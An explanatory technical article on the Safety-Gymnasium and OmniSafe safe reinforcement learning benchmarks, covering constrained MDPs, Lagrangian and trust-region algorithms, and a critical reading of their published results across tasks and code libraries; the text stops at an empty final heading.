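# Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe: comparing safe reinforcement learning algorithms

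## How the tasks and the algorithms work

Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated robot tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and OmniSafe is a code library of such algorithms. A group at Peking University built both. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns its observations into actions is called its policy, and the agent gradually changes this policy to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events such as driving into a hazard or exceeding a speed. The agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its cost under a limit. Researchers use the two projects to find out which algorithms do this best, and the group has published tables of results for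 both.

### Why cost is separate from reward

An alternative to a limit on unsafe events is a single score that subtracts a fixed penalty for each one. The size of the penalty has to be chosen before training, and the right size depends on how much reward the task offers. If it is too small, the agent can score higher by accepting accidents, and if it is too large, the agent does best by doing nothing. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports an abrupt change between these outcomes on one task of SafeLife, a different benchmark. Once the penalty weight passed about 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell to near zero, and no intermediate weight gave good results on both. One task in another benchmark doesn't show that fixed penalties always fail. But a limit is also easier to interpret than a weight, since "at most 25 unsafe steps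 per episode" is clear without knowing the reward scale.

The formal version of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. The constrained kind adds a cost function and a cost limit, d. If J^R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J^C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is:

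maximise J^R(π) subject to J^C(π) ≤ d

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that allows several costs, each with its own limit, and discounts events that lie further in the future. Its results use a simpler measure, the average cost per episode, with a limit of 25. In an episode of 1,000 steps where each unsafe step has a cost of 1, that allows 2.5% of the steps to be unsafe. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it even if some episodes go well over 25. It also doesn't limit the number of accidents during training.

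### Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO and OmniSafe

OpenAI released Safety-Gymnasium's predecessor, Safety Gym, in 2019 with three robots and three tasks, and later stopped maintaining it. The software that connected it to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, received no updates after 2021. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Navigation*, Ji and colleagues at Peking University describe Safety Gym as "widely used but unmaintained". Their replacement, Safety-Gymnasium, connects to MuJoCo directly and follows the interface of Gymnasium, the standard library for reinforcement learning environments. They kept the old robots and tasks, added new ones, and fixed a simulated range sensor that missed low-lying objects.

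The 2023 paper introduced the Safety-Gymnasium environments and SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, each in a single file. The paper's results came from SafePO. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a journal article first submitted in May 2023, presented a separate library of the same name. The two libraries share several developers and many algorithms, but their PPO-Lag scores come from different code.

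OmniSafe is built around adapters and wrappers. An adapter handles how the algorithm and the environment interact, while a wrapper adds a small reusable change, such as rescaling the actions. A researcher can replace an adapter or a wrapper without changing the learning code.

### The tasks

The navigation tasks put a robot on a flat floor among randomly placed objects. Point, the simplest robot, has one actuator to drive forwards or backwards and another to turn. Car steers with two independently driven wheels, and Racecar has powered rear wheels and a steering angle, like a real car. Ant and Doggo have four legs, so they must learn to walk as well as navigate. Point, Car and Doggo come from Safety Gym, and Safety-Gymnasium adds Racecar and Ant.

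Each task has three levels. Level 0 has no cost, and levels 1 and 2 add obstacles. The counts below come from the Safety-Gymnasium documentation entries for *Goal*, *Button*, *Push* and *Circle*.

| Task | What earns reward | Sources of cost at level 1 | Sources of cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a marked spot, which then moves | 8 hazards | 10 hazards, 10 vases |
| Button | Pressing the highlighted one of four buttons | 4 hazards, 4 gremlins, wrong buttons | 8 hazards, 6 gremlins, wrong buttons |
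| Push | Pushing a box to a marked spot | 2 hazards | 4 hazards, 4 pillars |
| Circle | Moving fast along a circle | 2 walls | 4 walls |

Hazards are circular areas that a robot can drive through, but it incurs a cost while inside one. Vases are fragile objects. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom*, touching or moving a vase incurs a cost at level 2 of Goal, but not at level 1, which has a single vase. Gremlins move on their own in a fixed pattern, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, and touching one incurs a cost. In Button, pressing a wrong button incurs no cost for ten steps after each success, because the environment has just switched to a new target.

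In Circle, the reward is the robot's speed along the circle, and it shrinks as the robot strays from the line. The walls are boundaries that the robot can pass through. They cut across the circle, so the most rewarding lap goes partly out of bounds, and a safe robot has to follow the walls for part of the way. Episodes last 500 steps, compared with 1,000 in the other three tasks, so the same limit of 25 allows twice the share of unsafe steps.

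Safety-Gymnasium's documentation is inconsistent about how much cost an event incurs. In the hazard formula in *Geom*, cost rises from zero at the rim to a maximum at the centre. Ji and colleagues also criticise Safety Gym for reducing every cost to 0 or 1, because this loses information such as how fast a vase moved after a collision. Yet Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* makes the same reduction by default, so cost counts unsafe steps regardless of their severity.

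The velocity tasks have no obstacles. Six simulated bodies (Hopper, Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Swimmer) earn reward for moving forward quickly, and every step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1. To set the limits, the developers trained PPO, a standard algorithm that optimizes only reward, for a million steps and took half the top speed it reached. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, the limits are 0.74 for Hopper and 3.21 for HalfCheetah. Humanoid's limit fell from 2.35 to 1.41 between versions and Hopper's nearly doubled, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. A good safe policy in these tasks runs just under the limit. There is no equally simple strategy for the navigation tasks because the layout changes from episode to episode.

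The suite also contains camera-based tasks, tasks for several cooperating agents, and a pair of simulated hands that throw and catch.

### One episode of SafetyPointGoal1

The name stands for the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. At the start, the environment scatters the robot, a goal, eight hazards and a vase over a square three units wide. OmniSafe's code gives the goal a size of 0.3 and each hazard a size of 0.2. If these sizes are radii, the hazards cover roughly a ninth of the square.

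The agent receives 60 numbers at each step, 12 from the robot's own motion sensors and 48 from simulated lidar. The lidar takes readings in 16 directions for each of three kinds of object (goal, hazards and vase). A reading of 0 means that nothing of that kind lies within three units in that direction. The number rises towards 1 as an object gets closer, so a hazard 0.3 units away gives a reading of 0.9. The observation does not include the cost the agent has already accumulated.

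The policy uses these numbers to produce two outputs, a push and a turn. The simulator moves the robot, and the environment returns reward and cost as separate values. The reward is (D_last − D_now)β, where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the step and β is a scale factor. These rewards add up to β times the total reduction in distance, so driving in circles earns no net reward. In the code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, a robot that comes within the goal's radius also gets a bonus, and the environment samples a new goal position while the hazards stay where they are.

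The robot can drive through hazards, and the episode still runs for its full 1,000 steps. If the robot reaches twelve goals but spends 31 steps inside hazards, its cost is 31, six over the limit. Going around the hazards would lower the cost, but the detours take time, so the robot might reach only ten goals.

### Lagrangian methods

Most of the algorithms in the comparisons build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). Both are on-policy, meaning they learn only from data gathered by the current version of the policy. In each round they collect a batch of experience (20,000 steps in SafePO), estimate which actions turned out better than expected, and make those actions more likely. They also keep the new policy close to the old one, because the batch is a poor guide to how a very different policy would perform. PPO does this crudely, by removing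 the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20%. TRPO sets an explicit limit on the distance between the two policies.

A Lagrangian method puts a price on cost and keeps adjusting the price. PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of PPO, works on J^R − λJ^C instead of J^R, where the multiplier λ is the price. In each round it also compares the average episode cost with the limit and updates the multiplier by the rule in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*:

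λ ← max(λ + η(J^C − d), 0)

Here η is a learning rate. With η = 0.035, a cost limit of 25 and an average cost of 35, the excess is 10 and λ rises by 0.35. If the next batch averages 20, λ falls by 0.175. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for unsafe behaviour.

SafePO uses the same learning rate as this plain rule but passes the excess through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate, so λ would rise by roughly 0.035 in this example, and by the same amount if the excess were 100.

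The plain rule tends to overshoot because λ, apart from its floor at zero, is a running total of how far cost has exceeded the limit. If an agent's cost is 10 over the limit for five rounds, the total rises by 50, and cost must then run below the limit by a total of 50 before λ returns to its starting value. Cost therefore swings above and below the limit.

The PID-Lagrangian method, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020, uses a remedy from control engineering. The multiplier becomes the sum of three terms: one proportional to the current excess, one to the accumulated excess (the integral) and one to the latest rise in cost (the derivative). The plain method uses only the integral term. The proportional term shrinks as soon as the excess does, and the derivative term raises the multiplier while cost is still climbing. SafePO's version is named CPPO-PID.

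### Trust-region methods

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, has no slowly adjusting price. In each round it looks for the best policy that both meets the cost limit and stays within a distance δ of the current policy. That problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO solves an approximation:

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

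The unknown x is the change to the network's weights. The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and c is the current excess J^C − d. H is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's behaviour responds to changes in the weights. Near the current policy, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear and distance as quadratic.

The small problem has an exact solution once the products H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b are known. SafePO's network for SafetyPointGoal1 has about 8,000 weights, so H has about 67 million entries. The algorithm therefore estimates the products with 15 iterations of the conjugate gradient method instead of inverting H. It then tries the proposed step and shortens it if it breaches the bounds on the sampled data. When no step can satisfy both constraints, CPO ignores reward for that round and takes a step to lower cost.

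In theory, this keeps the policy close to the limit at every update, but the linear estimate of cost is accurate only near the current policy, and the gradients are computed from a finite batch. Ji and colleagues point out that these approximations occasionally lead to inappropriate updates.

Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) updates the policy in two steps. It first takes a TRPO step towards higher reward, ignoring cost. If the result violates a linear approximation of the cost constraint, PCPO then moves the policy to the nearest point that satisfies it. PCPO uses much the same approximations as CPO.

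### First-order methods and two other approaches

FOCOPS and CUP aim at a similar constrained update with ordinary gradients only, so they need neither H nor conjugate gradients. FOCOPS (first order constrained optimization in policy space) begins by ignoring the neural network and asking what the ideal new policy would be if every action probability could change freely. The answer has a formula:

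π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp[(A^R − νA^C)/λ]

The current policy is π_k, and A^R and A^C measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's average in that state. The target policy π* gives more probability to actions with high reward and low cost. The multiplier ν sets the weight on cost and rises when cost exceeds the limit. λ, which has a different role here than in PPO-Lag, controls how far the policy may move from π_k. FOCOPS then trains the network to match π* as closely as possible.

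Like PCPO, CUP (conservative update policy) first improves reward and then corrects for cost, but it makes the correction by gradient descent. The loss it minimizes is the cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, plus the distance from the improved policy.

OmniSafe also includes methods that change the problem rather than the learning rule. Early termination ends an episode once its accumulated cost passes the limit, so the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observation and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. Ji and colleagues explain that converting a CMDP to this form in OmniSafe only requires changing the adapter.

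### Where the families overlap

The family names describe two separate choices: how an algorithm takes account of cost, and how it moves the policy.

| Algorithm | How cost enters | How the policy moves |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | Multiplier | First-order, clipped |
| CPPO-PID | PID multiplier | First-order, clipped |
| TRPO-Lag | Multiplier | Second-order, trust region |
| RCPO | Multiplier | Second-order, natural gradient |
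| CPO | Constraint within the step | Second-order, trust region |
| PCPO | Projection after the step | Second-order, trust region |
| FOCOPS | Multiplier within a target policy | First-order |
| CUP | Correction with a multiplier | First-order |

The Lagrangian and trust-region categories overlap. TRPO-Lag belongs to both, and OmniSafe builds it by making the same two changes to TRPO that turn PPO into PPO-Lag. FOCOPS starts from a trust-region problem and solves it with a multiplier and first-order updates. Terminology also varies, as Ji and colleagues contrast Lagrangian methods with "projection-based" ones and use CPO as an example of the latter. If PPO-Lag outperforms CPO, the reason could be its multiplier or its policy update. Comparing PPO-Lag with TRPO-Lag keeps the multiplier and changes the policy update, while comparing TRPO-Lag with CPO keeps the trust region and changes how cost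 is handled.

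## What the two published comparisons found

For the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments with a cost limit of 25. Forty of the environments combine five robots, four navigation tasks and two levels of difficulty. Six are single-agent velocity tasks, and the other eight are multi-agent velocity tasks, in which each agent controls part of one body. The results tables cover PPO and eight constrained algorithms on the single-agent tasks, and four algorithms on the multi-agent ones. Each figure is an average over ten evaluation runs and several random seeds, which fix the random numbers used in training. The tables include no standard deviations, so the difference between a cost of 24 and a cost of 26 may be chance.

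### Velocity tasks

On the six single-agent velocity tasks, PPO-Lag incurred 98% less cost and earned 45% less reward than unconstrained PPO. Most of that lost reward comes from the speed limit, since a policy held to half of PPO's top speed should earn very roughly half as much. Averaged over the six tasks, seven of the eight safe RL algorithms earned between 53% and 60% of PPO's reward, and PCPO earned 45%.

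Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks, and that the differences in reward were negligible. The cost claim is true of averages over the six tasks, but not of every task. Four of the 48 results exceed the limit of 25. TRPO-Lag had a cost of 59.85 on Humanoid and 25.23 on HalfCheetah, while on Swimmer FOCOPS had a cost of 32.62 and PPO-Lag 27.68. Rewards also differed considerably on some tasks. On Walker2d, TRPO-Lag earned 3,210 and CPPO-PID 1,704, but on Swimmer CPPO-PID earned 109 and TRPO-Lag 80.

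The same paper concludes that second-order algorithms earn less reward than first-order algorithms on velocity tasks but do better on navigation tasks. On velocity tasks, the four second-order algorithms averaged 52% of PPO's reward, and the four first-order algorithms averaged 56%. Most of that gap is due to PCPO, without which the second-order average is 55%.

In the multi-agent tasks, MAPPO-Lag, a multi-agent version of PPO-Lag, did better than MACPO, a multi-agent version of CPO. MAPPO-Lag met the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks and MACPO on four. On Walker2d, MAPPO-Lag earned a reward of 1,619 at a cost of 0.33, while MACPO earned 714 at a cost of 30.22. MACPO earned more reward on both HalfCheetah tasks but exceeded the cost limit on one of them.

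### Navigation tasks: who stays within the limit

Results vary much more on the navigation tasks. The table below shows on how many of the 20 level-1 tasks each algorithm finished with an average cost of 25 or less, and on how many of those it also earned at least half of PPO's reward.

| Algorithm | Policy update | Within the limit (of 20) | Within the limit, with at least half of PPO's reward |
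|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | First-order | 14 | 3 |
| CUP | First-order | 11 | 3 |
| CPPO-PID | First-order | 9 | 0 |
| PCPO | Second-order | 9 | 1 |
| TRPO-Lag | Second-order | 8 | 5 |
| CPO | Second-order | 8 | 3 |
| RCPO | Second-order | 7 | 4 |
| FOCOPS | First-order | 7 | 2 |

PPO-Lag clearly met the limit most often. But a robot can keep its cost low by achieving very little, and in six of the 14 tasks where PPO-Lag met the limit, it earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward. On DoggoGoal1, for example, it had no cost and a reward of 2.00, compared with 43.10 for PPO. TRPO-Lag met the limit less often, but when it did, it more often earned a substantial reward, meaning at least half of PPO's. That threshold is arbitrary, and with a threshold of a quarter, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag tie at seven tasks each.

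The counts are also sensitive to small differences in cost. TRPO-Lag exceeded the limit by less than 10% on three tasks, while PPO-Lag did so on none. Counting costs of up to 27.5 as safe would raise TRPO-Lag from 8 tasks to 11 and leave PPO-Lag at 14. PPO-Lag's lead disappears on the 20 level-2 tasks, where it and TRPO-Lag each met the limit on at least 11 and CUP met it on only six.

### Navigation tasks: reward and cost together

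The level-1 Goal tasks are the easiest to interpret because PPO learned them well with all five robots. Each cell below gives reward, then cost.

| Robot | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 12.46 / 37.62 | 18.99 / 22.87 | 20.52 / 27.44 |
| Car | 14.57 / 9.84 | 27.49 / 27.28 | 26.23 / 40.71 |
| Racecar | 2.90 / 12.70 | 13.40 / 19.20 | 13.30 / 64.50 |
| Ant | 21.33 / 23.60 | 20.64 / 18.50 | 15.35 / 13.80 |
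| Doggo | 2.00 / 0.00 | 7.88 / 17.25 | 12.73 / 12.40 |

With Car, TRPO-Lag earned nearly twice as much reward as PPO-Lag but slightly exceeded the cost limit. With Point, it earned more reward at a lower cost, and with Racecar, it earned more than four times as much while staying within the limit. Of the eight constrained algorithms, a second-order one earned the highest reward within the limit for every robot: TRPO-Lag for Point and Racecar, RCPO for Car and Ant, and CPO for Doggo.

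This supports part of what Ji and colleagues say about second-order algorithms on navigation tasks. They also say these algorithms have fewer and smoother violations, but the final costs don't show fewer violations. Over the 20 level-1 tasks, the second-order algorithms met the cost limit on 8 tasks on average, and the first-order algorithms on about 10.

PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag both use a Lagrange multiplier, so TRPO-Lag's extra reward with Point, Car and Racecar probably comes from its trust-region update. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because some of their learning rates also differ. With those three robots, TRPO-Lag and CPO earned similar rewards, but CPO's cost was higher each time, so the multiplier controlled cost better than the constraint inside CPO's update.

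On some Circle tasks, constrained algorithms earned more reward than PPO, even though PPO has no cost limit. On PointCircle1, CPO earned 92.10 and PPO earned 54.57. The best unconstrained policy can't earn less than the best constrained one, so PPO must have learned a suboptimal policy. PPO-Lag, CUP and FOCOPS earned between 44 and 48, while TRPO-Lag and RCPO earned about 91, so some of the gap may come from the underlying optimiser rather than from how each algorithm handles cost. The optimiser can't explain the whole gap, though, because CPPO-PID uses PPO's update and earned 93.84.

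Every algorithm that earned more reward than PPO on PointCircle1 also exceeded the cost limit. The trust-region method did more clearly better on PointCircle2, where TRPO-Lag earned a reward of 82.62 at a cost of 6.63 and PPO-Lag earned 41.60 at a cost of 19.92.

None of the eight constrained algorithms did well on the Button tasks. At level 1, none both met the cost limit and earned more than about a tenth of PPO's reward, and with Racecar none met the limit at all. The Push tasks are a poor test of safety because PPO barely learned them, earning between 0.46 and 1.13 per episode at level 1. On AntPush1, seven of the eight algorithms had zero cost, but none earned more than 0.15. These results count as successes in the table of limits met, although the robots hardly moved the box towards its goal.

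### OmniSafe's results

The journal article on OmniSafe by Ji and colleagues has no results table and refers readers to the online documentation. There, *On-Policy Algorithms* covers 14 tasks: the six velocity tasks, plus Goal and Button at both levels, each with Point and Car. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The published script uses five seeds, and the table includes standard deviations.

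The same group produced both comparisons, and many entries nearly match, so they don't independently replicate each other. For example, TRPO-Lag's cost on Humanoid is 59.56 in OmniSafe and 59.85 in the Safety-Gymnasium paper. OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of 117.37 for that result. If this is the deviation across the five seeds, it is close to the largest possible for costs with that average. One seed with a cost near 300 and four with almost none would produce it. TRPO-Lag's failure on Humanoid may therefore be due to one bad training run.

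OmniSafe also tests more algorithms. P3O adds a penalty to PPO's objective for exceeding the cost limit, and TRPO-PID combines TRPO with a PID multiplier. Simmer works like Sauté, but OmniSafe describes it as having an additional controller that adjusts the cost budget. The table below shows how many of the eight navigation tasks each algorithm finished within the limit, and its reward and cost on two of them.

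| Algorithm | Within the limit (of 8) | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0 | 25.52 / 43.32 | 4.04 / 40.00 |
| P3O | 0 | −1.10 / 50.58 | −0.34 / 52.86 |
| CUP | 1 | 6.14 / 36.12 | 3.50 / 39.56 |
| PCPO | 1 | 21.56 / 38.42 | 2.66 / 49.40 |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 15.23 / 31.66 | 5.89 / 38.24 |
| RCPO | 2 | 18.71 / 23.10 | 3.65 / 26.30 |
| TRPO-Lag | 2 | 27.04 / 26.80 | 6.93 / 31.16 |
| CPPO-PID | 2 | 10.60 / 30.66 | 1.18 / 29.42 |
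| PPO-Lag | 3 | 13.27 / 21.72 | 4.60 / 20.80 |
| TRPO-PID | 4 | 25.49 / 28.92 | 6.40 / 27.90 |
| PPO with Simmer | 4 | 8.45 / 18.98 | −1.97 / 12.80 |
| TRPO with Sauté | 5 | 16.67 / 23.58 | −3.13 / 9.04 |
| PPO with Sauté | 6 | 7.12 / 21.68 | −1.47 / 22.60 |
| TRPO with Simmer | 6 | 15.08 / 23.22 | −1.36 / 2.14 |
| PPO with early termination | 8 | 17.92 / 21.60 | 7.48 / 24.27 |
| TRPO with early termination | 8 | 22.09 / 17.97 | 9.52 / 25.00 |

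Nine of the 16 algorithms exceeded the limit on at least five of the eight tasks. Sauté and Simmer did better on cost, but their rewards were negative on every Button task.

On CarGoal1, PPO-Lag's average cost of 21.72 met the limit of 25, but its standard deviation was 32.06, so some of its results must have been far over the limit. TRPO-Lag's average was slightly too high at 26.80, but its standard deviation was only 5.64. Someone who needs predictable behaviour might prefer TRPO-Lag with a slightly stricter limit.

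Unlike the Safety-Gymnasium tables, OmniSafe's table includes TRPO without any cost limit. On CarGoal1, unconstrained TRPO earned 36.60 and PPO 33.41, a difference of about 10%. With a Lagrange multiplier added, TRPO-Lag earned twice as much as PPO-Lag. So TRPO is only slightly better than PPO at the navigation itself, and most of its advantage on this task appears only when the algorithm also has to limit cost.

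### Why early termination scores so well

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed early termination as a way to solve CMDPs. For the deterministic problems they analyse, they prove that ending episodes early doesn't change which policy is best, provided the reward for being cut off is low enough. They also note that an agent whose episodes keep ending early explores only a small part of the environment, which their own algorithm tries to correct with a learned summary of context. OmniSafe's versions apply early termination to PPO and TRPO.

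PPO and TRPO with early termination both kept cost at or under 25 on all eight navigation tasks. On each of the four Button tasks, one of the two also earned the most reward of any constrained algorithm. The margin was large on CarButton1, where PPO with early termination earned 4.47 and no constrained algorithm without early termination earned more than 1.49. It was small on PointButton2, where TRPO with early termination earned 8.35 (standard deviation 10.44) and RCPO earned 7.18, but RCPO's cost was 45.02.

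In ten of the 16 navigation results for early termination, the cost is exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of zero. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost and an episode stops when the total reaches 25, so every episode in these results used up its whole budget. (Under the definition in Sun and colleagues, the episode would continue until the total passed 25, so OmniSafe seems to stop one step earlier.) The cutoff kept the cost down in these tasks, and the policy would probably have exceeded the limit if the robot had carried on.

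Comparing costs is therefore unfair to the other algorithms, whose robots had to act for the full episode. The robots with early termination had less time to collect reward, so comparing rewards is, if anything, unfair to them. A rough calculation suggests they did learn something useful. On CarButton1, unconstrained TRPO earned 21.98 at a cost of 343.22. If reward and cost build up evenly, it would have earned about 1.6 by the time its cost reached 25. TRPO with early termination earned 4.34 for the same cost. On PointButton1, the same calculation gives 5.7 for unconstrained TRPO, while TRPO with early termination earned 9.52.

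A fairer test would apply the same cutoff to every trained policy, or remove it from all of them. Until someone runs that test, the Button results are most relevant where an operator can stop the robot at any moment. The CarGoal1 result is stronger evidence of safe behaviour. TRPO with early termination had an average cost of 17.97 on that task, so at least some episodes finished below the cost limit, and it had the highest reward of the algorithms that met the limit.

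### Violations during training

Ji and colleagues also compared costs throughout training. PPO-Lag's cost oscillated more than CPO's, spending more of the training far above the limit and more of it far below. CPPO-PID earned similar rewards to PPO-Lag, and its cost was far above the limit less often, as its designers intended.

According to SafePO's documentation, CPO's costs varied less than PPO-Lag's, but CPO exceeded the limit more often and had the higher cost overall. Which algorithm is safer in training depends on whether a few large violations are worse than many small ones.

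OmniSafe's *Case Study* reaches similar conclusions from four tasks and five seeds. PPO-Lag had the largest swings, and CPPO-PID, CUP and PPO with Sauté were steadier. However, the analysis discards data points more than three standard deviations from the average, which may remove the worst violations.

Steady training didn't reliably lead to a low final cost either. CPPO-PID met the cost limit on nine of the 20 level-1 navigation tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium paper, compared with 14 for PPO-Lag. P3O finished over the limit on all eight of OmniSafe's navigation tasks, although the case study describes it as relatively conservative.

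### Where simple methods are competitive

On velocity tasks, simple methods are competitive with trust-region methods. In the Safety-Gymnasium results, CUP and CPPO-PID met the safety constraint on all six single-agent tasks and earned more reward on average than CPO, PCPO or RCPO.

On the level-1 Goal tasks, first-order methods such as PPO-Lag usually got less reward than the best second-order methods. One of the strongest algorithms was TRPO-Lag, a second-order method that is also Lagrangian. These results favour a trust-region update, but they are not evidence against using a Lagrange multiplier.

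An algorithm can be competitive on the Button tasks without performing well, because in both sets of results, every algorithm without early termination either exceeded the limit or earned less than a fifth of PPO's reward.

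## How results change with the code and the settings

The rankings above come from two libraries that the same group wrote. A published description of an algorithm leaves many choices to the programmer, such as the size of the neural network, so two implementations of CPO can behave differently. Scores also depend on the cost limit and the length of training.

### The same algorithm in different libraries

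In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues compare SafePO with OpenAI's starter code from 2019, a library called RL-Safety-Algorithms and the original code for FOCOPS. The comparison covers ten tasks with a cost limit of 25 and gives no standard deviations. The table below shows the four navigation tasks. Each cell gives reward as a fraction of PPO's, then cost as a multiple of the limit, so a second number above 1 violates the limit.

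| Algorithm and code | CarButton1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 | PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, SafePO | 0.08 / 1.75 | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| CPO, OpenAI | 0.34 / 3.65 | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.81 / 1.99 |
| CPO, RL-Safety-Algorithms | −0.06 / 3.30 | 0.46 / 1.25 | 0.03 / 3.25 | 0.28 / 2.05 |
| TRPO-Lag, SafePO | −0.04 / 1.08 | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.27 / 1.29 | 0.72 / 0.91 |
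| TRPO-Lag, OpenAI | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 1.04 | 0.21 / 0.92 | 0.65 / 0.94 |
| TRPO-Lag, RL-Safety-Algorithms | −0.05 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.04 / 0.87 | 0.33 / 0.72 |
| PPO-Lag, SafePO | 0.01 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.22 / 1.32 | 0.47 / 1.50 |
| PPO-Lag, OpenAI | 0.02 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.96 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| FOCOPS, SafePO | 0.04 / 1.21 | 0.52 / 0.93 | 0.25 / 1.53 | 0.56 / 1.32 |
| FOCOPS, original | 0.53 / 6.02 | 0.79 / 2.45 | 0.70 / 3.74 | 0.81 / 1.53 |

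On CarButton1, CPO's cost is 1.75 times the limit in SafePO and more than three times the limit in the other two libraries. The difference is larger for FOCOPS. With the original code, the robot earned about half of PPO's reward at six times the permitted cost. With SafePO's version, its cost was close to the limit, but it earned almost no reward.

The choice of code can also change which algorithm looks best. In SafePO, TRPO-Lag clearly beat PPO-Lag on PointGoal1, with more reward and lower cost. In OpenAI's code, the two got almost the same reward, and PPO-Lag had the lower cost. On CarGoal1, TRPO-Lag got 1.9 times as much reward as PPO-Lag in SafePO and 1.4 times as much in OpenAI's code.

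Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO matches or outperforms the other code. They summarise each version by dividing its average reward by its average cost over the ten tasks, and SafePO has the highest ratio for all four algorithms. But this ratio keeps improving as cost falls below the limit, while a CMDP only requires cost to stay within the limit. The ratio also hides differences between groups of tasks. OpenAI's PPO-Lag met the limit on all four navigation tasks, while SafePO's met it on only two. SafePO's advantage is clearer on velocity tasks such as Humanoid, where SafePO's PPO-Lag earned 72% of PPO's reward and OpenAI's earned 7%. All three of OpenAI's algorithms earned 7% or less on Humanoid, so their handling of cost probably wasn't the problem.

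SafePO's developers say they followed each original paper strictly and compared their code line by line with accepted open-source versions. In the OmniSafe article, Ji and colleagues say that tests confirmed their code's consistency with the original papers' results. The FOCOPS scores show that checking against original results may miss large differences. On the six velocity tasks, the original code and SafePO's version earned similar rewards, except on Swimmer, where the original did better. The OmniSafe article cites the FOCOPS paper as the source of its velocity tasks, so the original code was probably designed with them in mind. Two versions can agree on those tasks and still behave very differently on Button.

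### The 2019 verdict on CPO

OpenAI's starter code accompanied the first large comparison of these algorithms. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag on the 18 Safety Gym tasks that have a cost, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds. They measured violations as a fraction of the amount by which unconstrained PPO exceeded the limit.

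| Algorithm | Reward (PPO = 1) | Excess cost (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 0.240 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

CPO earned the most reward of the three, but it removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost. Ray and colleagues called its poor performance surprising and concluded that approximation errors kept it from fully meeting the limit on virtually all the tasks, while Lagrangian methods met it more or less reliably. This result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, although Achiam was an author of both papers. The 2019 version left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 experiments had used. Ray and colleagues also tuned every algorithm by hand and warned that their scores might not be each one's best.

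In the library comparison, CPO exceeds the cost limit on all four navigation tasks in all three libraries. Its average cost across these tasks is 2.8 times the limit in OpenAI's code and 1.5 times in SafePO, which is newer. In the main results, SafePO's CPO meets the limit as often as SafePO's TRPO-Lag on level-1 navigation tasks, but OmniSafe's CPO never meets it on navigation tasks.

The 2019 results also give some support to trust-region updates. Without a cost limit, TRPO got 9% more reward than PPO over the 18 tasks. With a Lagrange multiplier, its lead grew to 38%. But the lead almost disappeared on the six Car tasks, where TRPO-Lag scored 0.374 and PPO-Lag scored 0.373.

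### Differences in plain PPO

Results differ between libraries even when there is no cost limit. OmniSafe's documentation compares its unconstrained algorithms with those in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, two general reinforcement learning libraries. On Ant, PPO scored 4,296 in OmniSafe, 2,607 in Tianshou and 1,781 in Stable-Baselines3. On HalfCheetah, it scored 3,507 in OmniSafe, 6,299 in Tianshou and 5,075 in Stable-Baselines3. On Swimmer, it scored 274 in Stable-Baselines3 and 38 in Tianshou.

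Most of these scores have large standard deviations, up to 2,225 for Stable-Baselines3 on HalfCheetah. The runs were probably also short, judging by OmniSafe's PPO, which scored 1,106 on Humanoid in this comparison but 9,116 in OmniSafe's main table after 10 million steps. Longer runs might narrow the gaps between libraries.

Even so, the gaps are large compared with those between safe RL algorithms. On Ant, the best PPO result is 2.4 times the worst, while in SafePO's results the best of the eight constrained algorithms got about 1.4 times the reward of the worst. A new algorithm's small lead on a velocity task therefore means little if the other algorithms' scores come from different code.

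### How the cost limit changes the ranking

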